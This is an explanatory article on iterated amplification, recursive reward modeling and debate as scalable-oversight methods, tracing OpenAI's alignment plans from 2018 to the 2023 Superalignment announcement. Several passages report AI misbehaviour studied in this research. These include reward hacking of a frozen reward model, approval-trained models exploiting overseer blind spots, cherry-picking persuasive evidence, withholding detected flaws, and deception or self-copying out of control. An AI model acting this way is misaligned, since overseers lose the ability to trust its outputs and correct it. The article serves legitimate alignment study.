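# The fading of iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as AI labs' alignment plans

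## What iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling propose

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are proposals for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. Both appeared in autumn 2018, the first from the AI company OpenAI and the second mostly from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what the people behind them intend. In August 2022 OpenAI named recursive reward modeling as the basis of its main work on using AI to help evaluate AI. By the end of May 2024 the leading advocates of the two proposals had left OpenAI, and the company had dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had announced less than a year earlier to align AI systems much smarter than people.

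Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling may have lapsed when the researchers behind them left, those researchers may already have found technical limits, or the work may continue under other names. Choosing between these three accounts requires some knowledge of how the two methods work, because the choice depends largely on what counts as the same idea.

### Tasks that people cannot judge

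Machine learning needs a training signal, meaning a measure of how well the system is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labeling a photograph or driving, either by doing the task or by judging an attempt. They called other tasks "beyond human scale," such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can do these tasks alone or judge an AI system's attempt by looking it over. It is sometimes possible to wait for the results, but for a new transit system each data point would take about ten years.

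The usual way to turn human judgment into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called reward. Learning an Atari game this way took thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could score by hand, so the 2017 group trained a second network, called a reward model, to do the scoring. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model learned to predict their picks, while the game-playing system learned to maximize the reward model's score.

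If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). A one-point lead means a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made. Each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of that time.

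It is unclear how anyone would write a formula for a good backflip, but the raters could recognize one. RLHF depends on raters being able to recognize good work. When they cannot, the reward model learns their mistakes, and the system in training may learn to exploit them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this as a fundamental difficulty that more careful raters would not remove, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

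The general name for the problem is scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted a little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where an overseer can judge work well but can't practically do so every time. A user who spent a few hours inspecting a cleaned office would know whether the job was good, but training needs a judgment on every attempt, so it relies on something quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the term meant supervision that keeps working after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses it in much the same way, for tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The term now also covers the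 family of methods that use AI to help people evaluate such work. In these methods, the "overseer" is whoever's judgment supplies the training signal, whether a person alone or a person with AI assistance.

Cost is still a problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that even if assisted overseers can tell good actions from bad ones, they will be too expensive to consult about every action. Cheaper but less accurate AI judges, including reward models, then do most of the scoring.

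Debate is closely related to both 2018 proposals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two AI agents that answer the same question and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge picks the winner, and each agent is trained to win. If the question is where to go on vacation, one agent might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows a single line of argument and doesn't hear most of what could be said about either place. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) notes that the judge only has to choose between competing solutions, not solve the problem. Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues found debate while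 trying to understand amplification better, and they expected the two to be similarly powerful in theory.

### Iterated amplification

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, announced on 22 October 2018, illustrates the idea with the job of defending a collection of servers and routers. No single person can manage every detail, but a person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A person can also do the smallest pieces, such as judging whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. If people can both divide the job and do its smallest pieces, an AI system can learn those pieces from them and then help a person with slightly larger ones. The answers they produce together can train the system to do the larger pieces by itself.

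Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned this into an algorithm in which a human expert, H, answers questions with help from X, the model being trained. Given a question Q, H poses a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H reads the answer before posing another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer to Q. The paper's notation for H and the copies of X working together is Amplify^H(X). X is then trained to produce directly the answers that this slower combined system reaches, a step called distillation. The cycle then repeats, with the improved X helping H.

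Human time is expensive, so the algorithm includes a stand-in for H, a second model called H′ that learns to predict what H would do. H′ has a fairly modest job. It learns which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers, and it never has to solve a whole problem. Four processes run in parallel:

1. Draw a question, let Amplify^H(X) answer it, and keep a transcript of every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
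2. Train H′ on these transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. Draw many more questions and let Amplify^H′(X), which involves no person, answer them.
4. Train X on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At the start X answers at random, so it is no help to H. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help with easy questions to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those answers too. Amplify^H(X) stays modestly more capable than X throughout, and the target X is trained to match improves as X does.

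If all goes well, the final X approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H. If every question splits into five and the splitting goes six levels deep, there are 15,625 questions at the bottom. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the theoretical limit as a massive tree of humans consulting each other, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The splitting serves only to generate training data, so X doesn't have to reason like a tree and can learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole.

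#### A worked example

One of the paper's test tasks shows the mechanism well, and a small case fits on a page. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to another place in the same set. Take six items and let σ send

1→3, 2→5, 3→4, 4→6, 5→1, 6→2.

The task is to find σᵏ(x), the item where x lands after k applications of σ. H can look up a single step. H also knows how to split the problem, because taking 2k steps is the same as taking k steps and then k more, or σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). An odd number of steps needs one extra single step at the end. Suppose the question is σ⁸(1).

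X is useless at first, but H can find σ²(1) by looking up that 1 goes to 3 and then that 3 goes to 4. X trains on questions of this size until it can answer them at once. It then knows that σ² sends 1 to 4, 2 to 1, 3 to 6, 4 to 2, 5 to 3 and 6 to 5. To find σ⁴(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 4, then asks for σ²(4) and gets 2, so the answer is 2. X then trains on fourth powers. To find σ⁸(1), H asks for σ⁴(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ⁴(2) and gets 4. Applying σ eight times to 1 gives the same answer.

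H never asked more than two questions, and each round doubled the distance X could cover. In the actual experiment, the permutations had up to 64 items and k went up to 63. New permutations kept appearing during training, so X could not succeed by memorizing one table.

The same example shows how an error can spread. If X had learned that σ²(4) is 5, H would have answered 5 for σ⁴(1), and X would have trained on 5 as though it were correct, because H has no answer key. The paper measured a mild form of this. Amplify^H′(X) is slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X is one level down, because it needs several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. As a partial safeguard, H could return a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive, but this misses errors that agree with one another.

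Amplification's training loop resembles that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to improve on its network's first guess, then trains the network to predict the search's result. But the rules of the game determine who won, whereas in amplification the standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the answers, and nothing outside the loop checks it.

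#### The five experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks, each with a known solution that they withheld from X.

| Task | Question for X | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x? | Look up the definition of x, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k steps? | Go half the steps, then half again | 7,000 |
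| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the part of the graph containing x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labeled one, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

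The experiments compared amplification with supervised learning, in which the same kind of model is trained on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. The aim was only to match supervised learning, because amplification is meant for cases where no one can supply the correct answers.

Amplification needed far less input from the expert than supervised learning did. Supervised learning took tens of millions of labeled examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the "decomposition oracle", the routine that played the part of H. X still trained on a very large number of question-and-answer pairs under amplification, but H′ and X generated them. The reduction in expert input is consistent with the paper's argument that learning to split a problem is strictly easier than learning to solve it.

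Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training answer takes between three and ten calls to both X and H′, and X trains on each answer about ten times before it is discarded, so generating the data takes about as much computation as training on it. Generating the data on a parallel machine kept the training time the same.

The experiments used a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human, H. According to the paper, they therefore gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would come up with. OpenAI's announcement said the same and added that the company planned to use real people later. The toy tasks also made it easier to choose training questions, which have to cover every subquestion that might come up. A suitable set was available from the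 start, whereas a designer would have to construct one for real work. The experiments showed that the loop can be stable even though X learns from a system that contains X, but only for problems where a correct way of splitting exists and somebody has already written it down.

For real tasks, the paper offers an argument whose key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, H could have copies of X estimate the costs, forecast usage, and look for groups of riders whom each design would serve badly. H would then weigh the results. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because X can learn from it even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one. The copies can work one after another and have no office politics, and human organizations outperform individuals even without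 these advantages.

Hubinger raises the possibility that some hard problems can be solved only by flashes of intuition, which a tree of people passing subquestions to each other may be unable to reproduce. If so, the method would fail on those problems. The toy tasks don't test this, because each was designed to split cleanly into smaller parts. Christiano himself later wrote about limits on what models trained this way could do.

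### Recursive reward modeling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how far the reward model used in RLHF could be extended. They proposed a research direction without promising that it would succeed, and stated two assumptions behind it.

Assumption 1 is that a machine can learn what users intend accurately enough. The reasons given are that most people can read each other's intentions, and that machine learning has done well with fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labeled examples.

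Assumption 2 is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The recursive part of the proposal depends mainly on this assumption. The paper acknowledges exceptions, such as when someone who cannot answer a yes-or-no question usually cannot tell whether "yes" is the right answer either. It proposes asking for an explanation as well, on the view that checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

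Ordinary reward modeling stops working when the user can no longer evaluate outcomes. The paper's examples include machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, and a new gene released into an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. The paper proposes to have AI agents help with the evaluation, and to train those agents by reward modeling too.

In recursive reward modeling, the user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough for the user to judge alone. The user then trains a second agent, A₂, on a harder task and judges its work with A₁'s help. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge agent Aₖ. It might summarize a large amount of data, supply background information, solve a subproblem for the user, or interpret what goes on inside Aₖ. The two agents learn different tasks, since Aₖ does the work and Aₖ₋₁ helps evaluate it, so Aₖ₋₁ is not simply a weaker version of Aₖ. The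 proposal suggests that in practice it might make more sense to train all the agents together, and that they might even be copies of one model.

The main example of recursive reward modeling is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. With plain RLHF, a person would have to read an entire novel for every score, which is slow and expensive. Instead, assistant agents summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose, and the user uses these reports to score the novel. Each report is easier to write than a novel because it covers one aspect of the book and is much shorter. Most educated people could write one, so the user can train the assistants by ordinary reward modeling. In another example, one agent runs experiments and writes research papers, and a second agent reviews its work.

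The user has to decide what the reports should cover, and the list has to be complete. If no report covers dialogue, the reward won't depend on its quality, and the author agent may do anything with the dialogue that raises its score elsewhere. Leike and colleagues hoped recursion could help here too, with one agent proposing a list of things to check and another pointing out what is missing from it.

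#### The analogy with quantifiers

To describe more formally which problems the method can reach, the paper uses an analogy from Irving and colleagues. It treats the user's judgment as a test φ that a piece of work passes or fails. Ordinary reward modeling then resembles the formula ∃x φ(x), "there exists an x that passes the test". The agent looks for x and the user applies φ. Problems of this form make up the class NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check. For example, the best known methods may take exponential time to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip takes little time.

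One level of recursion gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that there exists an x that passes the test φ for every y. Agent A₂ proposes x, its assistant A₁ responds with y, and the user judges x in light of y. In the novel example, this means roughly that there is a novel that satisfies the reader whatever flaw the assistant points out. Each further level adds another quantifier, alternating between "there exists" and "for every". Debate adds quantifiers in the same way, one per statement. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

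Leike and colleagues drew two inferences from this. Most experts believe that NP contains problems with no fast solution, which supports Assumption 2. Nearly every formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests that recursive reward modeling could cover a very wide range of tasks. The second inference is weaker than it sounds because the formula's quantifiers range over every possible value. It therefore assumes an agent that always finds the best x and an assistant that never misses the y that matters, and trained networks do neither. Irving and colleagues said that the comparisons in their own version were only analogies, and that they did not expect practical learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE.

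#### Whether errors accumulate

The paper leaves open the important question of whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. A₁ will make mistakes that distort the user's judgment of A₂, so A₂ learns something slightly wrong, and A₂ (or a relative of it) then assists with A₃. The errors might grow at every step, or they might shrink if several assistants check one another or if some are trained specifically to find mistakes. If someone could show that the errors stay within bounds and that reward modeling works at each step, an argument like mathematical induction would show that every agent in the sequence is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent makes it possible to train an aligned successor.

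Leike and colleagues ran no experiment on the recursive step. The evidence they cited came from ordinary reward modeling in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated motor control, and some of it was discouraging. In one Atari experiment, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent earned more reward from the model while its actual game score plummeted, because it had found ways to get high reward without playing well. Leike and colleagues call this kind of exploit possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. The main defense is to keep collecting human feedback during training, so that the user can spot and correct each new exploit. On tasks beyond the user's understanding, though, the user has to rely largely on the assistant to spot exploits, so the assistant's errors again become a concern.

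### How the two differ

The two proposals overlapped from the beginning. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification in which reward modeling replaces imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximize it, which is very close to recursive reward modeling. Bowman and colleagues group the two as methods in which people supervise a model with the help of a critique assistant and supervise the assistant in the same way. "Iterated amplification" can therefore mean either a broad framework that includes recursive reward modeling or the narrower method of the 2018 experiments, in which X learns to imitate an assisted person.

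In the narrow sense, the two methods differ in what they train the model to do, as Hubinger explains. Let Amp(M), the overseer in both methods, be a person who answers questions with access to a model M. Iterated amplification trains M to imitate Amp(M), so M learns to do what the overseer would do. Recursive reward modeling trains M to maximize a reward that a reward model has learned from Amp(M)'s feedback, so M learns to produce outcomes that the overseer approves of afterwards.

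Leike and colleagues illustrate the imitation approach by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask for the population of Denmark, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the three into an estimate. Amplification trains a model to reach the same answer as this reasoning. Under recursive reward modeling, the model could reach its number by any method, and the user, with whatever help was available, would judge the number and its accompanying explanation. Users may comment on the reasoning behind an outcome, but the method doesn't require it, and they may be unable to if the model is hard to interpret.

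Leike and colleagues thought that imitating expert reasoning aimed at greater interpretability and trust but might not be economically competitive, depending on how good the expert's reasoning was and whether Assumption 2 held for the task. Recursive reward modeling requires only feedback from people, which is often easier to give than a demonstration, and it can produce ideas that no human would have had. Leike and colleagues wanted to leave room for creativity like that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which played a famous move that no human would have recommended.

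Hubinger sees the same freedom as a danger. The theoretical limit of amplification is a tree made entirely of people, and one can at least reason about what people would do. The corresponding tree for recursive reward modeling also contains models that have each optimized for a reward, and their behavior is much harder to predict. If the overseer has a blind spot, a model that imitates the overseer will tend to reproduce the resulting mistake, while a model trained for the overseer's approval gains reward by finding and exploiting the blind spot.

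## How the two proposals became OpenAI's stated plan, 2018 to 2023

By the end of 2018, OpenAI had published iterated amplification and debate, and DeepMind had published recursive reward modeling. In its October 2018 announcement, OpenAI described amplification as a very early idea that might be a scalable approach to AI safety. The company was working to extend it, along with debate and learning from human feedback, to more realistic problems. This was a research project, and the announcement set out no wider plan for aligning the company's AI systems.

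Jan Leike, the lead author of the recursive reward modeling paper, brought the proposal to OpenAI. He joined in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind working on it and on RLHF, according to Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 podcast interview. *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a mentoring program for alignment researchers, credits him with developing OpenAI's approach to alignment research. By September 2021 he and Paul Christiano, the lead author of the amplification paper, had managed a project that drew on both proposals.

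### The August 2022 plan

Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu published OpenAI's plan, *Our approach to alignment research*, on 24 August 2022. They wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, to follow human intent. They treated this largely as the engineering problem of producing a training signal that would still be reliable for very smart systems. Under the plan, OpenAI would train its models on human feedback, train models to help people judge the work of other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves.

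Only human feedback was already in use in OpenAI's products. The three authors called RLHF the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI had used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger that had only learned to predict text. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT still failed at some simple instructions and was not always truthful. Nearly a year later, Leike told Filan that OpenAI still aligned its chatbot, ChatGPT, largely through RLHF.

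OpenAI's plan included the 2018 proposals under assisted evaluation. Leike, Schulman and Wu did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI, because people would be unable to judge much of its work. They wanted to use techniques like recursive reward modeling (RRM), debate and iterated amplification to help people evaluate it. Their next paragraph begins, "Currently our main direction is based on RRM."

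That sentence is strong evidence that recursive reward modeling mattered to OpenAI, but it covers only one of the three pillars, and "based on" could include simplified versions of the method. It also describes research in progress, and the plan gave no example of a deployed model that OpenAI had trained this way.

Iterated amplification appears only in the list of techniques. That December, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), Leike noted that some people count recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification, but that most use the name for a narrower version that relies on imitation. He objected that the narrower version gains nothing from judging work being easier than doing it. So amplification in the broad sense was at the center of the plan in 2022, while the imitation method that Christiano and colleagues had tested in 2018 was at most a secondary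 option. This suggests that the narrower method began to decline before the departures of 2024.

Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. The third pillar of their plan was therefore to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, who would then spend their time reviewing its work. Assisted evaluation was meant to help people supervise that system, so recursive reward modeling only had to work well enough for that.

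OpenAI also listed weaknesses in its plan. AI assistance might amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, which is close to the worry about accumulating errors that Leike and colleagues had raised in 2018. OpenAI also said it was investing too little in robustness and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Part of its main goal was to document how current alignment ideas could succeed or why they would fail.

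### The experiments behind the plan

Leike, Schulman and Wu cited three finished experiments as examples of work based on recursive reward modeling. They also said they hoped to release a set of coding tasks soon, chosen because people struggle to judge them without help.

#### Book summaries

Leike and Christiano managed the project that produced *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A person would ordinarily have to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it, and the novels used for training averaged more than 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting training data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example as their method.

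Their method used a fixed algorithm to cut each book into passages short enough for GPT-3 to read, and the model summarized each one. The algorithm then joined these summaries in batches, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each batch. This continued until one summary was left, with each step shortening the text by a factor of five to ten. A book of several hundred thousand words took four layers of summaries, including the final one.

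Human labelers worked on one step at a time, either writing a summary of the text in front of them or picking the better of two model-written summaries. Above the bottom layer, that text consisted of the model's own earlier summaries, which helped people judge its work on longer stretches of the book. A single model handled every layer. It learned first to imitate the labelers' summaries and then, through reinforcement learning, to score well on a reward model trained on their choices.

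Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which it had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 percent got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like a list of events.

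The evidence on the recursion itself was mixed. The model could apply its summarizing skill through all four layers, but a version trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as the version trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Whole-book summaries also scored well below any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating at each depth. This partly answers the question that Leike and colleagues had left open in 2018. The scores show that mistakes accumulated in the summaries, but nobody measured how much those mistakes distorted the human judgments used for training.

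One error shows how that could happen. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler one layer up, where the source text consists of earlier summaries, would see a marriage proposal there and have no reason to object when the next summary repeated it. Wu and colleagues pointed to similar trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may matter only much later, and with feelings that build through many hints, each too small for a chapter summary.

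The project counts as a test of both 2018 proposals, and Wu and colleagues described it as a form of each. But it left out two parts of iterated amplification. The algorithm split the tasks, so the model never learned to do that. There was also no distillation, which would have meant training a model to summarize a book directly. Such a model would have had to read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation, because most of the computation was in the bottom layer.

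In a side experiment with a smaller model on the opening passages, Wu and colleagues compared training on summaries people had written with training that also used people's choices between two summaries. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and about 10,000 choices clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. With only 5,000 of each, there was no such advantage over 10,000 written summaries. The choices were also three times as fast to collect. Recursive reward modeling relies on judgments, such as these choices, while the narrow form of amplification relies on demonstrations, such as the written summaries, so the experiment gave a modest practical reason to prefer recursive reward modeling.

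#### Answers with sources

The web-browsing experiment was *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which credits Christiano and another researcher, Beth Barnes, with suggesting the project. The researchers trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search the web, follow links, scroll, and save quotations, and it then wrote an answer citing those quotations.

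The quotations were meant to help the human judges, because checking whether a quotation supports a claim is much easier than checking the claim itself, which can take expertise and extensive independent research. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Their best system was trained on the demonstrations, produced 64 answers to each question and chose the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. With the citations removed, people preferred the system's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69 percent of the time.

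WebGPT tested whether evidence gathered by a model makes human feedback easier to give and good enough to train on. It had one level of assistance, and the same model wrote the answer and chose the evidence for it. This rewards the model for picking quotations that labelers find convincing, even if those quotations are not a fair sample of the evidence. The system sometimes relied on very poor sources. On a test of common misconceptions, it once answered that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

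As a remedy, Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, as in debate. They considered this a simple case of both recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification, since the model would help people evaluate its own work. They didn't try it in this project.

#### Critiques

The third experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), produced the plan's best-known result, a 50 percent increase in the flaws people found. The researchers trained language models on human-written examples to summarize one aspect of a short text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should have mentioned the setting is a video game.

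Labelers then had to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, either without help or after seeing up to eight critiques from the model. Some summaries came from the model, some from people trying to write a good one, and some from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

| Measure | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
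| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that their authors accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |

The results on deliberate flaws are the most convincing because somebody knew what was wrong with the summary. Without that knowledge, a labeler who reports more flaws may only be accepting bad suggestions. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so the help didn't lead to many more false alarms.

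The test was easy in other ways too. People took about ten minutes at most to judge a summary, most of the extra flaws were minor, and the instructions told labelers to read only as much of the text as they needed. Leike wondered whether the gain came partly from labelers not being very careful. Saunders and colleagues warned that the result might not carry over to tasks that are hard to judge, the kind recursive reward modeling is meant for.

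They also tested whether a model points out all the flaws it can detect. They had the model write two answers to a question, then chose between them using two methods. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. The other used its written critiques, with a person judging how serious they were. If the estimates pick better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect problems that it doesn't put into words. They found such a gap on the summaries, and it stayed about the same size as models grew. Results on four artificial tasks were inconsistent. For example, the estimates did better on one logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small, but he found it worrying that it did not shrink in larger models.

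This experiment tested one level of assistance and did not reach the recursive step of recursive reward modeling. The critic helped people judge summaries, but nobody used those better judgments to train the summarizer. Saunders and colleagues listed that as a possible next step, to be followed by training critics of critics. They also had not used reinforcement learning. Larger models were better at criticizing their own work even though that work was harder to criticize, but they did not know whether this would still hold if they used reinforcement learning to train models on both answering and critiquing.

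By August 2022, only the book project had repeated the cycle in which a model learns from assisted judgments and then assists with the next ones. Because every level of the project involved the same task, summarizing, it gave no evidence on whether an assistant trained for one task can help people supervise a quite different and harder one, as in the 2018 example of assistants that check a novelist's plot and prose.

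### Why Leike expected the approach to work

In December 2022, Leike defended the plan largely on the grounds that its goal was modest. He had once thought of alignment as a search for a permanent solution. He now thought people only needed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do most alignment research, and align it well enough for that job. Such a system wouldn't need an internet connection, long-term goals, or much knowledge of biology or human society. It also wouldn't have to compete with commercial products, so OpenAI could accept a slower or less capable system in return for closer supervision.

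The rise of language models had made him more hopeful. A few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would know little about what people value. Language models learn a great deal about that from text. RLHF had also worked well, though he had been unsure it would work at all when he began on it. The critique experiment made him more optimistic about recursive reward modeling in particular, because it suggested that helping human evaluators was easier than he had assumed.

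His central argument relied on an assumption he and his colleagues had also made in 2018, that evaluation is easier than generation. As long as that holds, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI system whose work they are judging. He wrote that recursive reward modeling would not scale forever, but that it only had to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

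As evidence that research is easier to judge than to produce, Leike cited NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted about a quarter of papers at random would still agree more than 60 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, and Leike claimed only that the principle seems to hold for getting a paper into NeurIPS.

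He also gave counterexamples. Writing your own signature, for example, is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He was more concerned about work that an AI system has designed to mislead. For instance, someone who controls only the random numbers used in a model's training can plant a hidden weakness in the model, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers are afraid to run a piece of code because it might be malicious, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

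### Whether the goal was any easier than the original problem

The main objection at the time was that an AI system able to do alignment research might be as hard to align as the AI it was meant to help align. Leike, Schulman and Wu had listed this among the limitations of their own plan. They wrote that the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from them.

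Leike associated a more specific version with researchers at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In their view, good alignment research requires finding creative ways to reach a goal. That ability is very general, so a system with it could also use it to seek power, while a system without it would miss important aspects of how dangerous AI behaves.

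Leike replied that much weaker systems could clearly help with the kind of research his team did, and that OpenAI would be able to show this by experiment. His example was a program that proves mathematical theorems. A simple proof checker can confirm every result, so the program could be useful without anyone having to trust it. The example shows that some help is safe, but it covers a small part of the job, because somebody still has to work out which statements are worth proving.

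In July 2023, Filan pressed Leike on what problems would be left for an automated alignment researcher to solve if people had already managed to align it. Such a system would have to be creative, good at planning and good at thinking about misalignment. Leike answered that aligning systems far smarter than people would require quite different techniques, possibly with mathematical guarantees. He said the first automated researchers would work on aligning their successors, which would take on the harder problems.

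As for the danger, he said it was an empirical question which skills would appear first as models grew. OpenAI could measure how well its models could deceive people or copy themselves out of the company's control, and compare that with how useful they were for research. The models also would not need long-term goals, because people could give them small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting experiments to follow a finished paper.

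Filan thought this was in tension with the aim of automating 99.9 percent of the work, because choosing the next experiment requires some view of the whole project. Leike proposed putting the wider goal into the instructions and training on people's judgments of each suggestion, without waiting years to see how the project turned out.

This reply is reasonable if people can recognize a promising research direction when they see one. Otherwise, the same training will produce a system good at proposing directions that only look promising. Recursive reward modeling rests on the same assumption, and the best evidence for that assumption in 2022 came from short summaries. OpenAI's models were not yet capable enough to test it on alignment research.

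### The Superalignment announcement

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The target was now superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and they hoped to solve the core technical problems of aligning it within four years. They planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Automating alignment research had been one of three pillars of the 2022 plan, but now the rest of the research was meant to serve that goal.

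OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the four years. Later purchases would not increase that amount. The promise was for work on aligning superintelligence as a whole, and OpenAI expected many others to contribute alongside the new team, which it called its "chief basic research bet." Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never got anything close to the 20 percent.

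To align the automated researcher, Leike and Sutskever wanted a scalable training method, ways to check the resulting model, and a test of the whole process. The training method would combine AI-assisted evaluation with an understanding of how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot, which the team soon studied in its work on weak-to-strong generalization. For the test, they planned to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their techniques detected the misalignment.

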